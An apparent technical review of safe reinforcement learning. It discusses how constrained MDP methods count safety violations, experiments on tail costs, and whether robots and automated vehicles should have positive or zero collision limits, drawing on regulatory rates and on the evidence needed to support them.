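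But when Ray and colleagues compared algorithms in Safety Gym two years later, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Whichever method is better, CPO succeeds when it reaches an average cost of about d, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

### Excesses that cancel out

Theorists measure safety during training by adding up how far each round's policy was over the limit. The total depends on whether rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. Suppose the limit is 25 and successive policies have expected costs of 50, 0, 50, 0 and so on. If rounds can offset each other, the differences of +25 and −25 cancel, and the total is zero after every pair. If only rounds over the limit count, every other round adds 25, and the total after 1,000 rounds is 12,500.

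Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, defined both totals and analysed two kinds of algorithm for small problems with unknown transition probabilities. One kind solves a linear program before every episode, and they proved that its sum of positive excesses over N episodes grows no faster than about √N, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. For the other kind, Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether a stronger result was possible. This gap mattered because Lagrangian methods are the ones that work with large neural networks.

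Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, showed that the gap is more than a weakness of the proofs. They ran Efroni and colleagues' Lagrangian algorithm on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The signed sum of violations stayed small, but the policies kept moving back and forth across the limit throughout training. Müller and colleagues point out that driving very carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one.

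Müller and colleagues found that changing the learning rate changed how fast the policies swung but not how far. Stooke and colleagues found that the swings shrank at higher rates. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues changed the rate for both the policy and λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues raised it only for λ.

Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms to the objective. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, and the other pulls λ slightly back towards zero in every round. They prove that the positive excesses then grow no faster than about N^0.93. This was the first such result for an efficient algorithm of this type, but at that rate, halving the average excess per episode takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times at √N. Their simulations did better after they tuned the settings by hand.

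*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) improves the rate by training against a limit slightly stricter than the real one. This safety margin shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number, so about a tenth of it remains after a million episodes. The sum of positive excesses stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. The reward lost relative to the best feasible policy grows as N^(5/6) over N episodes.

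Some recent work still uses the signed sum. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep a running balance of violations in the agent's state, so that good behaviour builds up credit against later violations. They prove that the total violation over T steps grows no faster than about √T. One of their examples is a wireless transmitter with a bound on its average delay, where such credit makes sense. They also mention robots with safety costs, where the credit would allow a robot to offset collisions with earlier safe behaviour.

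Even the sum of positive excesses can miss accidents, because it counts each policy's *expected* cost. The policy from the previous section that spends one episode in forty entirely in contact with an obstacle adds nothing to the sum. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) remove this averaging by setting a threshold for the cost of each state and adding up the excess at every step the agent actually takes, so that a safe step never offsets an unsafe one. Their algorithm keeps the total below about √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends this to costs that depend on the action as well as the state. It also permits violations while the agent explores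 and limits only their total.

### Safe after training, or throughout it

A bound on total violations doesn't determine which policy the engineer ends up with. The usual theorem for the Lagrangian loop applies to a mixture, which means running one policy picked at random from those produced in training. If half of those policies have a cost of 50 and half have a cost of 0, the mixture has an expected cost of 25 and is feasible. Engineers normally keep the last policy instead. In the toy model, stopping in round 4 would leave them with a policy that has a cost of 47, while stopping in round 10 would leave them with one that has a cost of 2.5.

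If training takes place in a simulator, the aim is to find one good policy in as few episodes as possible. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares how many episodes it takes to find a policy that may exceed the limit slightly with how many it takes to find one that may not exceed it at all. Ignoring constants, finding the stricter policy takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes, where H is the length of an episode and ζ is how far below the limit the safest policy can get. With episodes of 100 steps and ζ = 10, that is 100 times as many. The factor is far larger if the safest policy only just meets the limit.

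Müller et al. and Xiong et al. both point out that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot avoid all violations when it learns outside a simulator, because it cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Any method that promises safety from the first episode must therefore start with some knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe.

Earlier methods ran a safe policy for a while to build up surplus performance, then used the surplus to offset losses from risky experiments. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* that this does not protect a robot from damage while it learns to walk. They require expected performance in every episode to stay above a threshold set slightly below that of the safe policy. Their algorithm blends the safe policy with a more exploratory one and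 shifts towards the exploratory one as its estimates improve. In the long run it learns at nearly the same rate as an algorithm with no constraint. If no safe policy is available, it can extract one from a large enough set of recorded data.

Several methods from 2026 do something similar for a limit on cost:

- *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps track of the cost so far in an episode and has a pessimistic estimate of what the known safe policy would add from here on. The agent follows its own policy and hands over to the safe one when it must do so to stay within the limit. With high probability, the constraint on expected cost holds in every episode.
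- Vignola and colleagues draw many possible models of how the robot moves and accept a policy only if its expected cost is under a slightly lowered limit in all of them. This works if at least one of the models is close to the truth. They tested the idea on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past a stack of tyres, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. Starting from recorded drives, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. A version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs.
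- *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without a known safe policy by first spending a number of episodes looking for one. Policies may break the limit in that phase. With high probability, every policy that runs after it is feasible.

These are improvements on a loop that swings across the limit, but "safe" and "zero violation" in this literature still refer to an average. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) illustrates this in a proof. In the first episode, the algorithm runs a known safe policy with high enough probability that the expected cost would stay under the limit even if the alternative always incurred the maximum cost. Suppose the safe policy has an expected cost of 5, the limit is 25 and an episode can cost at most 1,000. Running the safe policy with probability 0.98 keeps the expected cost to at most 0.98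 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9. The constraint therefore holds even though one robot in fifty can spend its first episode under an untested policy, in violation at every step.

### How bad the worst episodes are

*Safety during training* can thus mean a low total cost, or a low expected cost for every policy. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, adds the aim of avoiding policies whose average cost is low but which occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost. Tetteh and Fleming have measured how common such policies are among finished policies.

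The experiments used five standard algorithms to train agents. Three combine a general-purpose method (SAC, TRPO or PPO) with a Lagrange multiplier. The other two are CPO and FOCOPS, both of which limit how far each update moves the policy. The tasks came from Safety Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, a point-like robot drives to one goal after another around hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each with a new layout, and the costs were compared with a limit of 25. The results include the mean cost over all episodes and the mean over the worst ten.

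| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ limit | Reward | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
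| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |

CPO on PointGoal1 is the only entry with a mean cost under the limit, at 19. Its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost, while the rest averaged less than 6. Someone who saw only the mean would have approved this agent, although it had learned little of the task and received about a ninth of the best agents' reward.

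All the other entries fail the ordinary CMDP constraint, even without considering the tail. So the problem in this table is largely that the algorithms did not meet the limit on the mean, and only partly that such a limit allows bad episodes.

An agent trained in this way chooses its actions partly at random, and the algorithms constrain the cost of that random policy. In their test, Tetteh and Fleming replaced each random choice with its average. This is common practice, but it means that they tested a slightly different policy, which may have affected the results.

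### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict from which states it could avoid violations. In most of these set-ups it pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable, and elsewhere tried to get out of danger.
- In 4 runs, the agent could see how much of its allowance of 25 was left in the episode. Once it had overspent, a penalty replaced the reward.
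- In 12 runs, λ responded to the worst of the last ten episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, instead of to the mean alone.
- In 9 runs, the agent estimated the whole distribution of future costs for each state and action, and the penalty applied to the upper end of it.

None of them worked. As the penalty on cost grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost of more than about 130, and that average often rose. On PointButton1, the two methods tested there left it between 200 and 420. An agent could stop pursuing its task and still be unsafe if, for example, it came to rest in a danger zone, where each remaining step adds to the cost.

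Results were very different on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d) earn reward for running and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming used their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalises the upper end of the predicted costs and steers exploration towards actions that might have high reward and low cost. In every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost below 25. The same was true of four of the five runs on Walker2d, and in the fifth the average was 28.3.

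The difference was not due to the special method. Without its focus on the upper end, or without its exploration rule, OQ-SAC still passed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and it earned more reward on Hopper. An ordinary SAC-Lagrangian agent passed on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the same algorithm far exceeded its limit of 25, with a mean cost of 308 overall and 597 in the worst tenth. In a single run with a training limit of 10, the cost in the worst tenth was 0 and the agent still earned a good reward. Lowering the limit on the mean can therefore be enough when the task allows it.

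On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC did no better than the older methods. No method earned a mean reward above 8, and mean costs in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 76 to 475. In a task where the robot pushes a box, OQ-SAC's mean cost was 20, which is under the limit, but its mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 204.

### Why running was easier than navigating

Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control its worst episodes if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within the limit, and their median reward was 2,931. On PointGoal2, the robot achieved almost nothing in the safe episodes. On PointButton1, some safe episodes were rewarding, but only 7% of episodes were safe. These results are consistent with what each task penalizes. In HalfCheetah, the robot can keep running just below the speed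 threshold, whereas the hazards in the navigation tasks often lie between the robot and its goal.

They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's reward stayed near 27, while the average for the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, that average reached 397 and the reward fell to 6.8. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern. The robot earned no reward and 94% of its episodes were safe, but the worst tenth still averaged 116, so a high share of safe episodes doesn't show that violations in the rest are small.

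The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, and the two groups also differ in their robots, rewards and kind of cost. None of the hazard counts gave a safe result, so that test never showed a task changing from controllable to uncontrollable. Most results rest on three training runs, and the 38 runs with stricter constraints used one run per setting. Each figure for the worst tenth comes from ten episodes. None of these methods found a safe and rewarding policy for the navigation tasks, but one may still exist.

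Each step in a danger zone also adds to the cost, even if the zone does not slow the robot down, so a cost of 139 does not mean 139 crashes. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted how cost built up over an episode, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated it over long stretches, which looks more like lingering in the wrong place than a single impact. In locomotion, the cost counts steps above a speed threshold, which need not hurt anyone. One step of contact with a person may be worse than a thousand steps in a painted circle, so how much harm the worst episodes would do depends on what the cost represents.

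## Why a single collision can be unacceptable, and the case for a budget

In the navigation and running experiments, a robot that lingered in a painted circle or ran slightly too fast hurt nobody. Now suppose that each unit of cost stands for a machine hitting a person. *SB-TRPO* takes the position that any positive limit is then a mistake, because robots that work near people cannot afford collisions. The argument for this position has four premises:

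1. Some harms are irreversible.
2. A safe trip does nothing for the person the robot hits on another trip.
3. Whether a robot must brake depends on where things are now, not on its record.
4. For a catastrophe, no limit above zero has a natural meaning.

Each premise is partly right. Together they rule out some budgets for harm, including a budget for avoidable collisions, but they don't show that zero is the only acceptable limit.

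### Harm that no one can undo

Many exploration algorithms send an agent to the states it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the guarantees for these algorithms assume a weak form of ergodicity, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under at least one policy. A helicopter that can crash violates this assumption because no policy gets it flying again after a crash. Most physical systems would break before these algorithms had explored much.

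When a state has no way out, a fleet's average can also differ greatly from what happens to one robot over time. If each robot has a 1% chance of destroying itself each day, an average of 99% of the robots that start a day finish it intact, but a particular robot has only a 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, chance of lasting a year. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that safe reinforcement learning often deals with such "fatal states", and therefore with non-ergodic reward processes.

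*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually learn optimal behavior in any environment from a very broad class. It proves that, under an assumption about the real environment, such an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated. The agent has to keep trying things to be sure of finding the best behavior, and some of those things are traps. The paper proposes letting a mentor do the exploring.

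The first premise is therefore true, but it does not imply a limit of zero. Moldovan and Abbeel considered certainty too restrictive, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. They let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.99. A policy meets this level if, when the operator recalls the robot at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ.

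Checking whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They first find the policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home from each state. They then solve a CMDP that maximizes exploration while limiting the expected chance of failing to return. If the required chance of return, δ, is 0.99, the resulting policy may lose one helicopter in a hundred.

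Irreversible failures also include some that can be budgeted for. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface, because dropping it is an irreversible failure of the task. Yet a restaurant can budget for broken glasses and buy new ones. The restaurant owns the glasses and gains from the robot's work, whereas a person the robot injures may not share in that gain.

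### The person who pays for the average

Expected cost counts collisions regardless of who is hit. If 20 workers each have a 1-in-200 chance of injury on a trip, the expected cost is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if one worker has a 1-in-10 chance and the other 19 have none. A cost limit therefore treats the two cases as equally safe.

The first warehouse can reasonably be defended if its robots replaced forklifts that injured more people and everyone on the floor faces the same risk. The average over trips then reflects each worker's own risk, and each could sensibly accept the robots in advance. Trips that were safe for others don't help a worker who later gets hurt, but the arrangement was still fair to that worker.

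The reply fails in the second warehouse, where one person bears all the risk, and for a visitor who gains nothing from the robots. A designer can partly fix this within a CMDP by giving each group or location its own cost function and limit. The second premise therefore supports a limit on each person's risk, but doesn't require that risk to be zero.

### A clean record and the next pedestrian

According to Zhao and colleagues, collision avoidance for cars is a constraint on the present state alone and does not depend on past trajectories or random variables. They are right about the past, because hitting a pedestrian is equally unacceptable whether the car has driven for a year without a crash or crashed yesterday.

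But the present state matters partly because of what can follow from it. In the earlier braking example, a car that has not yet hit anyone can already be too close to stop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, call per-step limits "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance", but they also warn that checking each step's cost separately is not enough. A racing car may have to start slowing down 20 steps before it reaches an obstacle, so the constraint has to account for future steps.

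Randomness causes a second difficulty. Suppose a robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sliding off an icy ramp each time it crosses. A single crossing is fairly safe, but the robot has a 63% chance of falling within a thousand crossings, and it is certain to fall eventually if it keeps crossing forever. The ramp is the same state each time, so labeling it "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't capture how the risk depends on the number of crossings.

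Moldovan and Abbeel make the same point with a small example in which two policies start with the same action and visit the same state. One meets a safety level of 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a trap. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of states. If repeated exposure matters, the constraint has to count it, as a sum over the trajectory does.

### What a budget does well

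Chow and colleagues prefer to define safety over whole trajectories, and they object to replacing a limit on the total with a limit on each step. A per-step limit can keep the agent safe even during training, but it is conservative. Suppose a robot may use 100 units of energy over 50 steps. A limit of 2 units per step keeps it within that total, but also rules out a ramp that takes 5 units per step for four steps, even if the whole trip would use only 60.

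Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, argue that cumulative constraints are more general, for two reasons. The first is that a total can express a per-step ban if the designer counts each forbidden step as 1 and requires the undiscounted total to be at most 0. This is correct, but it only shows that CMDPs are flexible in form. It doesn't support a positive limit, because the limit in their construction is zero.

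The second reason does support a budget in some cases. In a video game, a player can survive a certain number of attacks before losing, and that number can't be divided among the individual moments of the game in advance, so the right constraint is on the total. But the player who takes the hits also gains from taking them, and starts the next game with full health. A pedestrian struck by a car gains nothing from the collision, and the injuries remain when the car's next trip begins.

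Strict constraints can also make a car too cautious, since it could satisfy almost any collision constraint by never driving. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, a study of automated driving at intersections without traffic lights, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn that fixed, conservative safety constraints can make a car brake too early and yield too often.

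### Zero risk is out of reach

Suppose that whatever the robot does, each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, perhaps because a worker may stumble into it. Over a trip of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. Over an endless run, it is 1. No policy can meet a limit of zero in this model, so the designer cannot use that limit to choose a careful robot over a reckless one.

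On the road, a car can be hit even while it is stopped. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, in which an oncoming car struck one of the stationary robotaxis at speed and pushed it into the other. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. The month before, in Atlanta, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a robotaxi that had stopped to yield to it, according to the company's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

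The robotaxis would have avoided both crashes if they had stayed in the depot, but many of their passengers would then have traveled with human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows Waymo's comparison of their crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark |
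|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

This amounts to roughly 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The human injury benchmark is corrected for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's rate. There were also 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. By this comparison, requiring zero collisions before any robotaxi could drive would have led to about 840 more injury crashes.

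Supporters of a ban can reply that it should cover only collisions the machine can avoid. European law already imposes such duties. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must instead reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

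When another vehicle cuts in, the duty to avoid a crash depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, most automated vehicles must avoid the crash if this time is above 1.41 seconds, which is how long a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² and loses about a quarter of a second before the brakes take full effect. These duties depend on the situation at that moment, as Zhao and colleagues would want, and a good record does not relax them.

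### Rates that regulators accept

Some collisions will remain even if a vehicle fulfills every such duty, so regulators also need a way to judge them. The fourth premise is relevant here. *SB-TRPO* objects that using a positive cost limit confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. This is fair for the limit of 25 in Safety Gym, but engineers can also derive a limit from outside the training process, for instance from the accident record of the system the machine will replace.

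Aircraft certification has used explicit failure rates for decades. European and American authorities expect any failure condition that could destroy a large aircraft to have an average probability of at most about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, be able to cause such a condition.

In a footnote, the European Commission's regulation on automated vehicles suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that the vehicle creates no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would create in comparable services and situations.

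The figure comes from aggregated data on EU road accidents, according to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research center. It therefore doesn't reflect what a careful driver or current technology could achieve, which manufacturers must also take into account where data exist. The JRC notes that people are less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles and suggests raising the criteria over time. The ETSC, a European road safety organization, objects to old averages because a valet parking system, for example, could end up with a criterion based on decades-old national data for quite different vehicles.

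The JRC also refers manufacturers to ISO 21448 for methods of estimating the risk. This international standard covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as a sensor that works poorly in certain weather. The suggested rate itself comes from the accident data.

The latest UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't set a single number for that level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine the level, and treats no approach as better than the others.

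Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and keep reporting on performance after the vehicles are on the road (UN News, 2026). One of the two new instruments, draft UN Regulation 185, is still pending. According to a July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

### Are these rates cost limits with smaller numbers?

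A limit such as "at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour" can formally be written as a constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. If the cost is the number of deaths at each step, the constraint limits the long-run average cost. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds, so the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per episode. Safety Gym's limit of 25 is about nine billion times larger, though it counts steps in contact with hazards rather than deaths.

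The two kinds of number count different things, but this difference is the easiest to remove. The JRC lists several measures that manufacturers could use, including rates of death, injury and collision, and the energy of impact. A designer could give each level of severity its own cost and limit in a CMDP.

Making a learning algorithm respond to such a small limit is harder. With a limit of 0.000000003, almost every batch of episodes in the Lagrangian loop contains no deaths, so λ stays at or near zero until someone dies. The algorithm would need a more frequent warning sign, such as near misses or short times to collision.

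The largest difference is the limit's purpose. Suppose a robotaxi that drives carefully causes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and the limit is 10⁻⁷. If driving faster earns more fares, the optimal policy may use the whole allowance, as in the earlier examples, which would cause ten times as many deaths.

The regulators' rates are ceilings on the risk that remains after other precautions. A European vehicle that met the suggested death rate but hit a pedestrian in plain view at 40 km/h would still have broken a specific duty. An aircraft with a low calculated failure rate would still fail certification if one faulty part could bring it down. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafts also rely heavily on safety management and in-service monitoring. A CMDP with one cost limit contains none of these additional requirements.

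### How much evidence a low rate requires

If a robot collides with probability p on each trip, the chance that n trips pass without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trips without a collision, which is enough to bring this chance down to 0.05.

| Claim | Exposure needed, with no event |
|---|---|
| Collisions in fewer than 3% of episodes | 100 episodes |
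| Fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Fewer than one collision per million trips | 3 million trips |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour | 3 billion hours |

A warehouse robot that makes 20 trips a day would need about 410 years to complete three million trips, and a fleet of a thousand would need five months. If one collision occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trips. These calculations assume that nothing relevant changes during testing, so a major software update may require restarting the count.

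Robotaxi fleets are now large enough to support some of these claims. Waymo has reported driving more than four million miles a week, so it covers 14 million miles in less than four weeks. Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so claims about them require more driving. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, the 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. Even with no deaths, that would be less than half the hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

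For rarer events, manufacturers need indirect evidence. The JRC accepts simulations that sample many traffic scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs in reality. This is much faster than road testing, but a simulation that leaves out an important scenario or models the sensors' weaknesses badly will underestimate the risk. Companies can also replay recorded drives with the current software and turn any near failures into new test scenarios.

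Another method is to split a rare failure into more common ones. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if two separate sensors both miss the person, and each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail once in 100 million encounters. A tester can check each sensor with about 30,000 encounters instead of checking the whole car with 300 million. The reliability of this method depends on how good the evidence is that the misses are independent. If 1% of one sensor's misses happen in fog that also blinds the other, the joint failure rate is at least one in a million, about a hundred times higher.

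### When a budget is acceptable

Five questions help decide whether a positive cost limit suits a particular harm: whether the harm is reversible, whether its costs are additive, who bears it, how many events the limit allows across the whole fleet, and whether anyone can verify that the system meets the limit.

| | Battery use | Wear | Speeding | Hitting a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by recharging | Yes, by replacing the part | Only if it causes no crash | Often not |
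| Do the costs add up? | Within one charge | Roughly, until the part fails | Poorly | As a count of injuries, but not for the person hurt |
| Who bears it? | The operator | The operator | Mostly other road users | The person hit |
| What happens across a fleet? | Higher energy bills | Regular replacements | Many risky moments | Injuries every year, even at very low rates |
| Can anyone verify the limit? | Yes, with a meter | Yes, by inspection | Yes, from speed records | Only with very large amounts of driving |

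An expected-cost constraint doesn't quite fit even battery use, which is the standard example of a harmless budget and one that *SB-TRPO* also uses. Suppose a battery holds 100 units, and a robot needs 50 on half its trips and 150 on the other half. Its average is exactly 100, yet it runs flat on half its trips. An average is the right constraint for the electricity bill, which adds up across trips, but the charge used from one battery has to stay under the limit on each trip. Running flat occasionally is tolerable if someone only has to fetch the robot, but not if the battery powers a drone above a crowd.

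Wear passes all five tests as long as the operator replaces parts in time. A worn bearing costs money, and an operator can trade that cost against speed. But worn brakes can eventually cause a crash. The operator can still plan how fast they wear, but also needs a firm rule for taking the vehicle out of service before they become dangerous.

Whether some speeding is acceptable depends on the place. On an empty test track, it is reasonable to train a robot with a limit on the number of steps it spends above some speed. Near people, that count is a poor measure of danger, since ten steps at 1 km/h over the limit are far less dangerous than one step at 40 km/h over it. Driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 raises a car's kinetic energy by 44%. *SB-TRPO* argues that automated vehicles must never break speed limits in safety-critical zones. A ban is practical there because the vehicle controls its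 speed and violations are easy to check. A budget would let the vehicle speed outside a school if it drove slowly elsewhere.

A thousand warehouse robots that each make 20 trips a day complete 7.3 million trips a year. If they collide with a person once per million trips, they hit about seven people a year. At the limit of 0.1 collisions per trip from the earlier examples, they could hit 730,000. If the robots could have avoided those seven collisions by driving more slowly, a budget that permits them allows workers to be injured for the sake of faster deliveries. But if the collisions were unavoidable and the forklifts used to hit 40 people a year, the robots are an improvement, and seven a year is a sensible limit for the operator to monitor and lower.

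## Setting the cost limit to zero

A designer who wants to forbid every avoidable collision can keep the CMDP and set its cost limit d to 0. If no cost is negative, this limit expresses the requirement exactly, because a policy with an expected discounted cost of zero has no violations, with probability one. Training an agent to meet the requirement is much harder, because the standard algorithms work best when some policies have a cost strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

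### Why zero expected cost means no violations

Suppose every violation costs 1, and let pₜ be the probability of a violation at step t. The expected discounted cost is then

p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …

No term is negative, so the sum is 0 only if every term is 0. Because γᵗ is positive, every pₜ must be 0. The probability of at least one violation is at most p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …, which is also 0. Conversely, a policy that never causes a violation has an expected cost of 0.

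The argument also works when violations have different costs. If the cost at step t could be positive, it would be at least some m > 0 with some probability q > 0. That would add at least γᵗmq to the expected cost, making it positive.

In a proof in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) rewrite the requirement that, with probability one, no damage ever occurs as the equivalent requirement that expected total damage is zero. This lets them apply known results about ordinary CMDPs, including that the best policy needs only the current state to choose an action.

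A zero limit closes most of the loopholes described earlier. A crash at step 1,000 adds only 0.00004 to the discounted cost, but that still exceeds the limit. A policy that always crashes the robot when it starts at the loading dock is infeasible, even if only one trip in a million starts there. Haviv's objection no longer applies either, because the remaining limit is 0 in every state the robot can reach, whatever might have happened elsewhere.

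The equivalence fails if costs can be negative, since a safe step with a cost of −1 could then offset a collision. Wachi and colleagues say their assumption about the sign of the cost is important for this kind of analysis. The equivalence also fails for the long-run average cost, which can be 0 even if the robot never stops colliding. The exception is when the designer makes failure permanent in the model and assigns a cost to every step after it, as Omidi and colleagues do.

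### A multiplier without a ceiling

Most proofs about Lagrangian algorithms assume the Slater condition, which is that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The amount of room is called the slack, ξ. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the slack to prove an upper bound on the optimal λ.

Let R* be the highest reward of any feasible policy, and let a more careful policy have reward R and an expected cost of d − ξ. For a given λ, a policy's score is its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds d. The careful policy's cost is under the limit, so it scores R + λξ. At the optimal λ, the best score of any policy equals R*. Therefore R + λξ ≤ R*, which gives

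λ ≤ (R* − R) / ξ.

If rewards can differ by at most 100, λ is at most 1,000 when the slack is 0.1 and at most 10,000 when the slack is 0.01. With no slack, λ has no bound.

Ding and colleagues call the Slater condition mild because engineers usually know of a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) still describes the condition as standard. However, it fails when the limit is zero, because even a robot that never moves cannot have a cost below zero.

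With less slack, an algorithm also needs more data to stay strictly within the limit. The method in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which trains against a slightly tighter limit, fails when the limit is zero, because the tighter limit would be negative and no policy could meet it. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without the Slater condition, no method that learns from recorded data can ensure that its final policy stays within the limit.

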